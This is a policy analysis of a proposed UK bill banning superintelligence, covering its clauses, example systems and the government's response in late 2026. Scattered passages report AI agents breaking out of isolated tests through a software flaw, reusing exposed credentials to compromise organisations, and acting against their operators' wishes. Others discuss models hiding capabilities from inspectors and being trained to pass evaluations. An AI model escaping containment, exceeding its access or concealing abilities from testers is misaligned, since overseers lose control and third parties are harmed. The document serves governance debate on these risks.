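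Clause 25 would let inspectors enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems without a warrant. They would not need to suspect a company of anything if it was already subject to the duties on compute suppliers or the monitoring rules for developers. An inspector could prevent the company from watching the test or keeping the results. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass. According to Mondaq, AISI's research suggests that models' cheating could become harder to detect as they grow more capable, so inspectors would sometimes have to work out whether a model was hiding what it could do.

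The Home Secretary would also have two ways of stopping work. A suspension notice would require a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the work would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Under clause 29, she could also give an emergency direction if a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that threatened national security, even if no one had done anything wrong. She could then order a company to stop using a system for up to six months at a time, and renew the order after giving Parliament her reasons.

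This power is much wider than the one in Sobel's shutdown amendment, because it could stop an experimental model before it had done any damage. But unlike the amendment, the draft bill includes no right to ask the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation. A company would have to seek judicial review, in which the court usually decides whether a minister acted lawfully rather than whether she was right.

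Clause 38 limits the offences to activities in the UK. An activity counts if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place in the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its researchers could be covered even if the computers training their model were in the United States. A manager in California who directed work in London could be covered too. A company that did everything abroad would commit no offence, and one that wanted to continue the work could move its researchers out of Britain.

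Clause 32 of the bill says the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide. A court could in principle decide whether she had tried, but she would not break the law by failing to secure one. The treaty should include inspections and ways of persuading other countries to join, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Meanwhile, the government would have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year, report annually on its efforts, and prepare a plan for what to do if somebody built superintelligence anyway.

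The draft would require the government to work with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and with any other countries the Home Secretary considers appropriate. These could include China, but the draft does not name it. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel said he wanted AI safety to form part of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 would be a better setting for negotiations than the Five Eyes because China is a member.

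### A protein-structure predictor

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It is far better at this than any person, and its predictions help scientists study diseases and look for drugs. ControlAI praises specialised systems like this in its campaign statement, so a well-drafted ban should not cover them.

The bill would leave AlphaFold mostly unrestricted. AlphaFold is an AI system under clause 2, but it cannot overpower the police or the army, and it has none of the four precursor skills. A scientist decides which protein to study and what to do with the answer. The developers might have to tell a cloud company what they wanted its computers for. The Home Secretary's precautions would also apply to them in theory, but should amount to very little because they have to be proportionate to the risk.

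A system that designed new proteins would be a harder case. It could help a scientist make a useful enzyme or a dangerous toxin. As long as the scientist was in charge, the system would still lack the precursor skill of developing weapons. But clause 3 does not require independence, so a prosecutor might argue that a tool capable of designing a pathogen to disable the armed forces was an ASI system. The argument seems strained, and courts generally resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, but a developer facing a possible life sentence would prefer not to rely on that.

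The answer would change again if a company connected the design system to an AI agent that chose its own targets, ordered materials and ran a laboratory. The combined system might be able to develop a biological weapon on its own. The bill rightly treats it differently from the original tool, even though both use the same protein model.

### A general model that can hack unaided

By autumn 2026, models that could hack without help existed. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed credentials on other services. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq reports that the models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, rather than by deliberately escaping.

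Such models almost certainly have the precursor skill of cyber-attack, but it is uncertain whether they are also ASI systems. A model that could break into military or police networks might "circumvent" the authorities and seriously damage national security, though breaking into a technology company is not enough. On a broad reading of clause 3, which the word "circumvent" supports, a very good hacking model could be a superintelligence even if it was mediocre at everything else. A narrower reading, which the bill's title supports, would require something closer to overpowering the state.

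A lot of money could depend on which reading a court chose. Under the broad reading, any British business that intentionally ran such a model could be operating an ASI system, whether it used the model for hacking or for writing invoices. The bill does not exempt products already on the market when it becomes law.

Even on the narrow reading, the bill would affect models already on sale. An update that made an existing model materially better at hacking could be an offence, and so could extra training by a customer. The draft is not retrospective, so developers would not be punished for training they had finished before the Act came into force. But the Home Secretary could use an emergency direction to stop people running even a model that had not changed. AI companies typically update their leading products several times a year, so most would come under these rules within months.

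The bill would be a particular problem for companies that defend computer systems, because they need tools that can find the same weaknesses an attacker would. If a British security company deliberately trained a model to break into clients' networks with their permission, the model could also break into other networks without permission. The company would be facilitating the development of superintelligence under clause 7, and its good intentions would be no defence. Foreign attackers would meanwhile keep improving their own models.

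The drafters evidently considered beneficial purposes and decided not to accept them as an excuse. Their decision is understandable, because a company that wanted to build the world's most capable hacking system could also use an exception for defensive research. But the bill could be amended to allow licensed defensive work under inspection. It currently doesn't exempt even the government, since clause 11 applies the main offences to the Crown. A government tester who gave a model extra training to find the limits of its abilities might also be designing a material improvement in its skill.

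### Agents that do AI research

Clause 14 bans the automation of AI research outright. The fear is that AI systems could design better AI systems, which would design better ones still, until people no longer understood or controlled the process. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the approach of this kind of self-improvement "a dangerous tipping point", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

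In a hypothetical case, a London laboratory asks a group of AI agents to make its next model cheaper to train. A researcher approves their first experiment in the evening. Overnight, the agents run it, come up with three more, choose the most promising and rewrite the training method, without anyone approving these later steps.

This would probably be an offence. Under clause 6, agents act with "material autonomy" if they determine or influence the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. If the agents had stopped after the first experiment and waited for a person to approve the next, the laboratory would not have broken this part of the law.

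The bill's rule is clearer than the one in *A Narrow Path*, which would ban AI from playing a "major role" in AI research. Under the bill, an AI assistant could write all of the code if people decided what to do at each stage. A company can check who approved an experiment more easily than it can measure how much of the thinking the AI did.

Approval can become a formality. A tired researcher might click "approve" on 200 proposals in ten minutes without understanding any of them. For the precursor skills, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the definition of automated research has no such condition. The drafters could copy the phrase into clause 6. They could also define "material stage", since a company that counted a month of experiments as one stage would need only one approval.

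It is also unclear who would be breaking the law. Clause 6 defines automated AI research as the *objective* of enabling AI systems to do research, while clause 14 bans *activities* that fall within that description. This clearly covers a company that builds research agents, and it might also cover a university student who uses agents bought from someone else to improve a program that recognises birds. The student's project poses no danger, but the draft sets no minimum size, and the maximum penalty is life imprisonment. The Home Secretary might be able to exclude small projects in the regulations.

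The ban would also cover safety research, because the activities in clause 6 include testing and validating AI systems and designing ways for them to correct themselves. Some researchers hope AI can help work out how to control more powerful AI, because there may be too few people to do it in time. Under the ban, they could continue this work only with human approval at every stage. Supporters can reply that an AI able to invent ways to make other AI safe could probably also invent ways to make it more powerful. A law that exempted safety research would then depend on the company's own description of what its agents were doing.

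### Other definitions of superintelligence

Critics of a ban often say that superintelligence is too uncertain a concept to legislate on. In November 2025 the government told the Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it, but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It declined to back Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower action, as Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day of its introduction. Other proposals have defined superintelligence differently:

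| Text | When a system counts as superintelligence | Must it act by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI Security Bill | It can seriously damage UK security by overcoming the authorities | No |
| Shutdown amendment | It can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Yes |
| US bill, as summarised on 3 September | It matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Implied only for the threat to humanity |
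| US bill, as summarised on 23 September | It exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Implied only for the threat to humanity |
| MIRI's draft treaty | It is so superhuman at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Implied |

ControlAI quotes the shutdown amendment's definition as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This is narrower than clause 3, because a system must be able to do all three autonomously, but it is just as vague, since "upend international stability" could mean many things. The amendment used the definition only to say what ministers should include in a regular report, so if they misunderstood it, Parliament would get a worse report but nobody would go to prison. The bill needed a more exact definition than the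 amendment did, and ControlAI did not really produce one.

The American sponsors changed their description of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar first defined it as any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that the chatbots of 2026 already matched an average person on a broad range of tasks, so the ban might have applied to products millions of people were using. The later release, reproduced by the Orlando Advocate, raised the standard to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". That seems closer to what the sponsors meant, but it still doesn't specify which people the AI has to exceed or how to count domains.

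Sanders' office also said the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Under the official summary, a federal agency would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. A company that found one during testing could then remove it and keep the system, whereas under the office's description it would have to give the system up.

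Researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested a more careful way of comparing AI with people, which Lord Tarassenko cited in the Lords in January 2026. On their scale, a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The researchers rate general and narrow ability separately, and they reserve the term superintelligence for systems that are superhuman across a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold is superhuman only at a narrow task. A law that ignored the distinction between general and narrow ability would ban protein prediction and chess programs.

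A legislator could use the scale to clarify the American definition, for example by banning any system above the 99th percentile on 80% of an official list of tasks. Developers would then know what to measure. But they could evade the ban by deliberately leaving a system bad at more than a fifth of the tasks, or by training it to hide its ability during tests. A system that was brilliant at hacking and biology but useless at everything else would be legal. The ban is also supposed to prevent developers from building a system above the threshold, but they might not know that a model had exceeded it until they had already built it.

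Limits on training compute avoid that problem. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text, this gives:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

The developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, and an inspector can compare that figure with the number of chips in use. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training with more than 10^24 operations, so this model would be illegal. The developer would know that without having to guess what the model might be able to do.

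Compute is a poor guide to danger, however. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a model of proteins that it released in 2024. A strict limit could ban its successors unless the treaty made an exception for specialised systems. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, after five years 10^24 operations would achieve what had once taken 32 times as many. A fixed limit would slowly stop working, which is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research.

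The four approaches treat the three test cases very differently:

| System | Damage it could do (clause 3) | Better than people at most tasks | More than 10^24 training operations | Automated AI research (clause 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Legal | Legal | Banned only if very large | Legal |
| General model that can hack unaided | Possibly banned | Legal unless its other skills are as strong | Banned if it is a leading model | Legal unless it also automates research |
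| Agents that do AI research | Probably legal until they can threaten the state | Legal unless their other skills are as strong | Banned if they run on a leading model | Banned without human approval at each stage |

Clause 3 targets the danger directly, which makes it the hardest of these to evade by redesigning a system. It is also the hardest to apply in time, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat the army, and experts who had to guess would disagree. Prosecutors would probably rely on the precursor offences instead, since they could more easily prove that a company had trained a model to hack or let its agents run experiments unsupervised.

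ControlAI's bill addresses some of the complaints about vague definitions in *A Narrow Path* by naming specific skills and activities and letting ministers update the details as the technology changes. But it leaves ministers to decide how much improvement in a skill is too much, and it sets the maximum penalty at life imprisonment before they have decided. A more cautious draft would reserve the heaviest sentences for people who deliberately tried to build a system that could overpower the state, and use fines and suspension notices for developers whose models had only become better at a listed skill.

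## What Parliament and the government did, September to December 2026

The government had already refused to support Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill when he introduced it on 8 September. Less than three months later, Andy Burnham told MPs that AI could soon outpace people's ability to control it, and that he wanted an international agreement to prevent this. ControlAI had been asking British politicians to say something like this since 2024. But AI agents had also broken into real companies that summer, a researcher had left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The campaign therefore deserves only some of the credit for the change, and possibly only a little.

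### The government's position before the bill

Burnham inherited no plan for a law on the most powerful AI. On 16 July, four days before he took office, a minister answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026). Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at Cabinet meetings, but later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to do it, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports. The Financial Times thought AI had been a "largely peripheral" issue for him in July, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

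On 4 September the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan asking for an update on several AI issues, starting with the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) gave Parliament the government's account. He said that agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had done things their operators did not intend. One had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test, and in another case hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days.

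Narayan treated these mainly as failures of security. The agents were all in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and he thought existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He promised £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving agents, and said the government would consider strengthening its cyber-security guidance. He did not announce a law on the companies that develop the models.

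He may well have been right about what would have prevented these incidents. But two leading AI companies and the government's own testing body had all failed to follow good practice, which is a reason to doubt that guidance is enough. Narayan also accepted that AI would pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if it advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it. ControlAI's supporters believe this is already happening.

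### The bill and the letter of 11 September

Sobel had announced his bill in July in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He called the attack on Hugging Face "an early warning shot" and said more than 125 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign. He thought the bill would make the government confront the danger, though he did not expect it to produce an international agreement by itself.

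The government told journalists that a ban was not the "right approach", although Figueiredo reported that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. It has apparently never explained in detail what it thinks is wrong with the bill. It did not object to the vague definition of superintelligence or the life sentences, which a better-drafted ban could fix, and it did not support such a ban.

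Three days after the bill's introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support it. They also asked him to build "a coalition of the willing" and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027. Stan reports that 15 signatories were former ministers. The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, and Arlene Foster, who had spoken for a prohibition in the Lords in January.

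This letter is the clearest count of support for a ban in the UK Parliament, because the campaign statement asks only for binding regulation. Its 70 signatories make up about 5% of the members of the two Houses. If all 70 had also signed the campaign statement, roughly three-quarters of the statement's 93 supporters at Westminster would have gone on to support a ban. The share could be lower, since some of the 70 may never have signed the statement.

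Even a share of one-half would be a good result for ControlAI's plan of starting with a mild request and asking for more later. It would mean that many signatories were already willing to go beyond regulation or had become willing. We can't tell which from the letter, because they signed it after the summer's incidents and nobody had asked them in the spring. Signing it also did not commit anyone to vote for the bill.

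Other politicians put pressure on Burnham that month without asking for ControlAI's ban. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill to deal with the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. Mondaq quotes Sobel as saying that no country's approach to AI was "fit for purpose". The committee's proposal would help meet the campaign statement's request for regulation, as long as the law covered the companies developing the most powerful models. But a law written to protect human rights would not need to ban superintelligence, and might deal mostly with surveillance or discrimination.

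Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in what he called the unsafe development of superintelligence. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had just said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years.

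The report about Anthropic exposed a weakness in British policy. AISI has no legal right to examine a model, so a company can refuse. The binding regulation Labour promised in 2024 could have given AISI that right.

### The second reading and Ben Lake's debate

Parliament had listed Sobel's bill for second reading on Friday 13 November, but MPs almost certainly did not debate it. Six days later Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, said he was proud to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI ever held in the Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). He would hardly have said this if MPs had debated a ban on superintelligence there the Friday before.

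Perhaps someone objected when the bill's turn came, or Sobel postponed it himself, as sponsors often do when their bill is too far down the list. Either way, the outcome is weak evidence of how many MPs want a ban.

Lake, who had signed ControlAI's statement, had been trying to hold his debate for some time. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced it for the evening of 26 October, but it took place on 19 November. The Backbench Business Committee, a group of MPs that allocates debate time to subjects ministers have not chosen, gave him the November slot.

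Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on developing what he called "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted Britain to lead international talks through the G20. This was nearly everything ControlAI asks for, although restrictions can fall short of a ban. As evidence of the danger, he cited AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and an engineer who had recently left Anthropic warning of an existential threat within the decade.

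Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports Lake's argument that regulation had fallen behind the technology, but not the minister's answer. Burnham had already called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation, so Lake was partly asking him to do more of what he said he wanted to do.

### A regulator with the power to stop training

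The most detailed official proposal came from the Commons business committee, whose chair is the Labour MP Liam Byrne. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, came out in mid-November. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from AISI. SCL, a British organisation for technology lawyers, lists what the regulator could do:

- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims
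- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit the release of a system
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

The committee had heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but it found that each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether its own models met it. Former employees told MPs that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the fear of losing money discouraged staff from raising concerns. The committee therefore also asked for whistleblower protection, compulsory reporting of accidents and near misses, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm.

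The committee's scheme includes the binding regulation that ControlAI's signatories asked for, and adds a good deal more. The power to pause training matters most to people who fear superintelligence, because a regulator that could act only when a model is released might act too late. ControlAI's bill would forbid superintelligence in law, whereas the committee's scheme would let ministers decide which risks were acceptable and have the regulator enforce their decision. A government could use these powers to prevent superintelligence if it was cautious, or leave them unused if it wanted to win a race.

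The committee made a more conventional case than ControlAI did. It estimated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt AI more readily if they trusted the safeguards. Ministers who want growth can accept this argument without considering the risk of extinction. The committee also wanted the government to publish its aims for the G20 within three months and to assess the options for a treaty, but it didn't want international talks to delay a domestic law.

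The committee asked for the bill in the next parliamentary session, but the current one began only in May 2026, and Mondaq did not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. Companies might not have to obey the new rules until 2028 or later. The government could introduce a bill sooner, but had not said it would.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's safeguards

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain about this. They were particularly worried about companies using AI to build their next models, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI develops better AI without people. They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety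 techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Some of their evidence came from the companies. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing almost six working days' worth of work by AI agents each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the letter, AISI acknowledged how much of this evidence relied on the companies' own estimates. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

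De Zoete and Burnikell argued that if AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes could pass from one generation of models to the next. This could happen without full recursive self-improvement. ControlAI's bill would ban automated AI research for much the same reason. AISI agreed with much of the campaign's account of the problem, but its response was far milder. It proposed draft voluntary standards for the industry, covering subjects such as how to monitor advanced models and how open to be about automated research.

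Burnham read from the letter the next day at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the select committees question the prime minister. He set out four safeguards, and Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, provides a transcript:

| Burnham's safeguard | What ControlAI wants on the same point |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene | No superintelligence at all, because nobody knows how to control it |
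| Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Legal duties, with inspectors who can enter premises |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies | Checks by the state, backed by criminal penalties |
| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Specialised AI for science and public services |

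The first safeguard could require something close to a ban. If AISI is right that there is no reliable evidence today's safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, a government that insisted on control would have to refuse permission to build them until the evidence improved. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He offered the safeguards as the start of a conversation, and they would not bind any company unless governments turned them into law.

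Burnham wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Sobel and the 70 parliamentarians had also asked him to use the G20, but for a treaty banning superintelligence. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States is a member, and Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press, 2026). A text that Trump would accept might not restrain American companies much.

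In September Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that advanced models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months. If that continued, the models available at the summit would manage tasks about five times as long as models could a year earlier, in November 2026. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), also mentioned £500 million from the Budget, shared between cyber-defence, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which Sobel and Lord Clement-Jones had wanted to add a shutdown power. The government planned its own amendment, but only to promise a review of whether the new rules should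 cover government services. It had already rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq.

On 2 December Times Radio asked Narayan whether he agreed with an AI expert who lost sleep over the possibility of human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he said. A year earlier, in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he had only repeated the government's line that superintelligence was uncertain but should be taken seriously.

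Narayan's remark was the closest any minister in Burnham's government had come to publicly acknowledging the risk, which is the first thing ControlAI asks of politicians. But he was answering a question about someone else's fears, and according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, he immediately turned to Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies, which he called the "most chronic risk". His long-term answer was to build AI in Britain, "shaped by our values". That would not make a superintelligence controllable unless British companies understood control better than American ones.

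### What changed the government's mind

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that his intervention had come from AISI and from conversations with people at the leading AI companies and with other leaders. Some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to step in. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also praised Narayan for improving everyone's understanding of the subject and said he had heard comments from "various quarters". He did not mention ControlAI, the letter from the 70 parliamentarians or Sobel's bill.

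Burnham's proposals also support his account of what influenced him, though politicians don't always know what influenced them, and a prime minister has reasons to credit his own experts before a campaign group he has turned down. Compulsory incident reports and independent evaluators are closer to what AISI and the companies had been discussing than to ControlAI's bill. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Amodei published principles for AI legislation in November that included independent evaluators, audits and measures to manage the pace of development. Amodei, who runs an AI company, was asking for more on pace than Burnham was.

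The cyberattack on the DWP came days before Burnham's evidence and probably made it more urgent. The department took some services offline, but benefits continued and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack showed that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, thought it had taken this attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

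Neither can explain what Burnham did in September, when he had already promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. The DWP attack is also poor evidence for a ban on superintelligence. Investigators had not identified the attackers, but as far as anyone knew, they were people using AI as a tool. ControlAI warns about something much closer to what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents acted against their operators' wishes.

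The July incident therefore better explains the change that began in September. The science committee asked about it, Narayan had to account for it, and Lake relied on similar breaches in his speech. It also gave ControlAI's supporters an example to cite. Baroness Berger told Fortune (2026) that she "could not believe" how far down the news she had to scroll to find it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September then put the risk of extinction itself in the news. Coxon was an insider with nothing obvious to gain, so politicians could not easily dismiss his warning as marketing.

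But the demand for a ban predated the incidents. LabourList had published a call for a law against pursuing superintelligence in December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Choices, and Public Policies* (1984) that policies tend to change when a pressing problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Groups that already have a proposal can then take advantage of an event they did not cause. ControlAI had a bill, an MP willing to introduce it and dozens of parliamentarians who already knew the argument.

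ControlAI's influence on Parliament is well documented. It wrote Sobel's bill, advised on the shutdown amendment and published the September letter. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records that Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened his debate on a moratorium. Without ControlAI, Parliament would probably still have discussed AI a great deal in autumn 2026, but it would have been much less likely to have a detailed bill to ban superintelligence before it.

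Its influence on ministers is much harder to find. Narayan was answering parliamentary questions about superintelligence in 2025 and later helped to educate the Cabinet. If the campaign's supporters made him take the subject seriously, they may have influenced Burnham indirectly. Burnham may also have got the idea of using the G20 from the campaign, since Sobel recommended it in July and the 70 parliamentarians did so in September. But a prime minister who was about to lead the G20 during a run of alarming AI incidents could easily have thought of it himself.

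### How to tell whether the campaign mattered

Researchers could start with the government's own records. Ministers publish lists of their meetings, and the lists for late 2026 will show whether ControlAI met them after two years of meeting mostly backbenchers. Internal emails and briefing papers, some of them available through freedom of information requests, would be better evidence. A note to Burnham citing the September letter as a reason to act on AI would show a direct effect. If officials mentioned the letter only when drafting a refusal, it probably made little difference.

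A second test would compare legislators. Everyone in Parliament heard about the same incidents, so any extra activity by the campaign's supporters might be due to the campaign. Suppose that the share of signatories who spoke about losing control of AI rose from 10% in the first half of 2026 to 40% in the autumn, and that the share of similar MPs who had not signed rose from 2% to 12%. The incidents could account for a rise of about 10 percentage points in both groups, leaving 20 points for the campaign to explain. (These figures are invented.)

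Even that result would need caution, because people who sign a statement about AI may react more strongly to news about it anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing legislators ControlAI briefed before July with others who had agreed to a briefing but were still waiting for one, since both groups would have been interested enough to accept.

Other countries provide a rougher comparison. ControlAI had no published list of supporters in the European Parliament, but Ursula von der Leyen offered in September to work with Britain and others on AI safety. This suggests that the incidents alone could persuade a political leader to seek international cooperation. If governments that ControlAI had never lobbied went on to propose much the same safeguards as Burnham, it would be hard to give the campaign much credit for his proposals.

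The most convincing evidence of the campaign's influence would be a government policy that resembled ControlAI's proposals and nobody else's, such as an offence of developing superintelligence or a treaty to prohibit it. Ministers had adopted no such policy by early December. A recorded vote in which most of the 70 parliamentarians backed a ban against their party's instructions would also show that the campaign had produced more than signatures.

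### From signature to statute

The table shows how far each request had got by 2 December 2026. The shutdown amendment's supporters are the 12 MPs and three peers who had signed one of its two versions by the end of August.

| Request | Legislators in support | Parliament | Government | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the risk of extinction | No separate count | Peers and MPs raised it in debates | The AI minister said he was "incredibly worried" | None needed |
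| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 signed the campaign statement | Two committees called for an AI law | Promised in 2024, but no bill | No |
| Emergency shutdown powers | 12 MPs and 3 peers sponsored an amendment | Debated in the Commons in June, without a vote | Rejected | No |
| A British ban on developing superintelligence | More than 70 signed the September letter | Sobel introduced a bill, which had almost certainly not had a second-reading debate | Refused to support the bill | No |
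| An international ban | More than 70 signed the September letter | Debated in the Lords in January, and a committee asked ministers to assess options for a wider AI treaty | Wants a G20 compact on AI safety, without a ban | No treaty |
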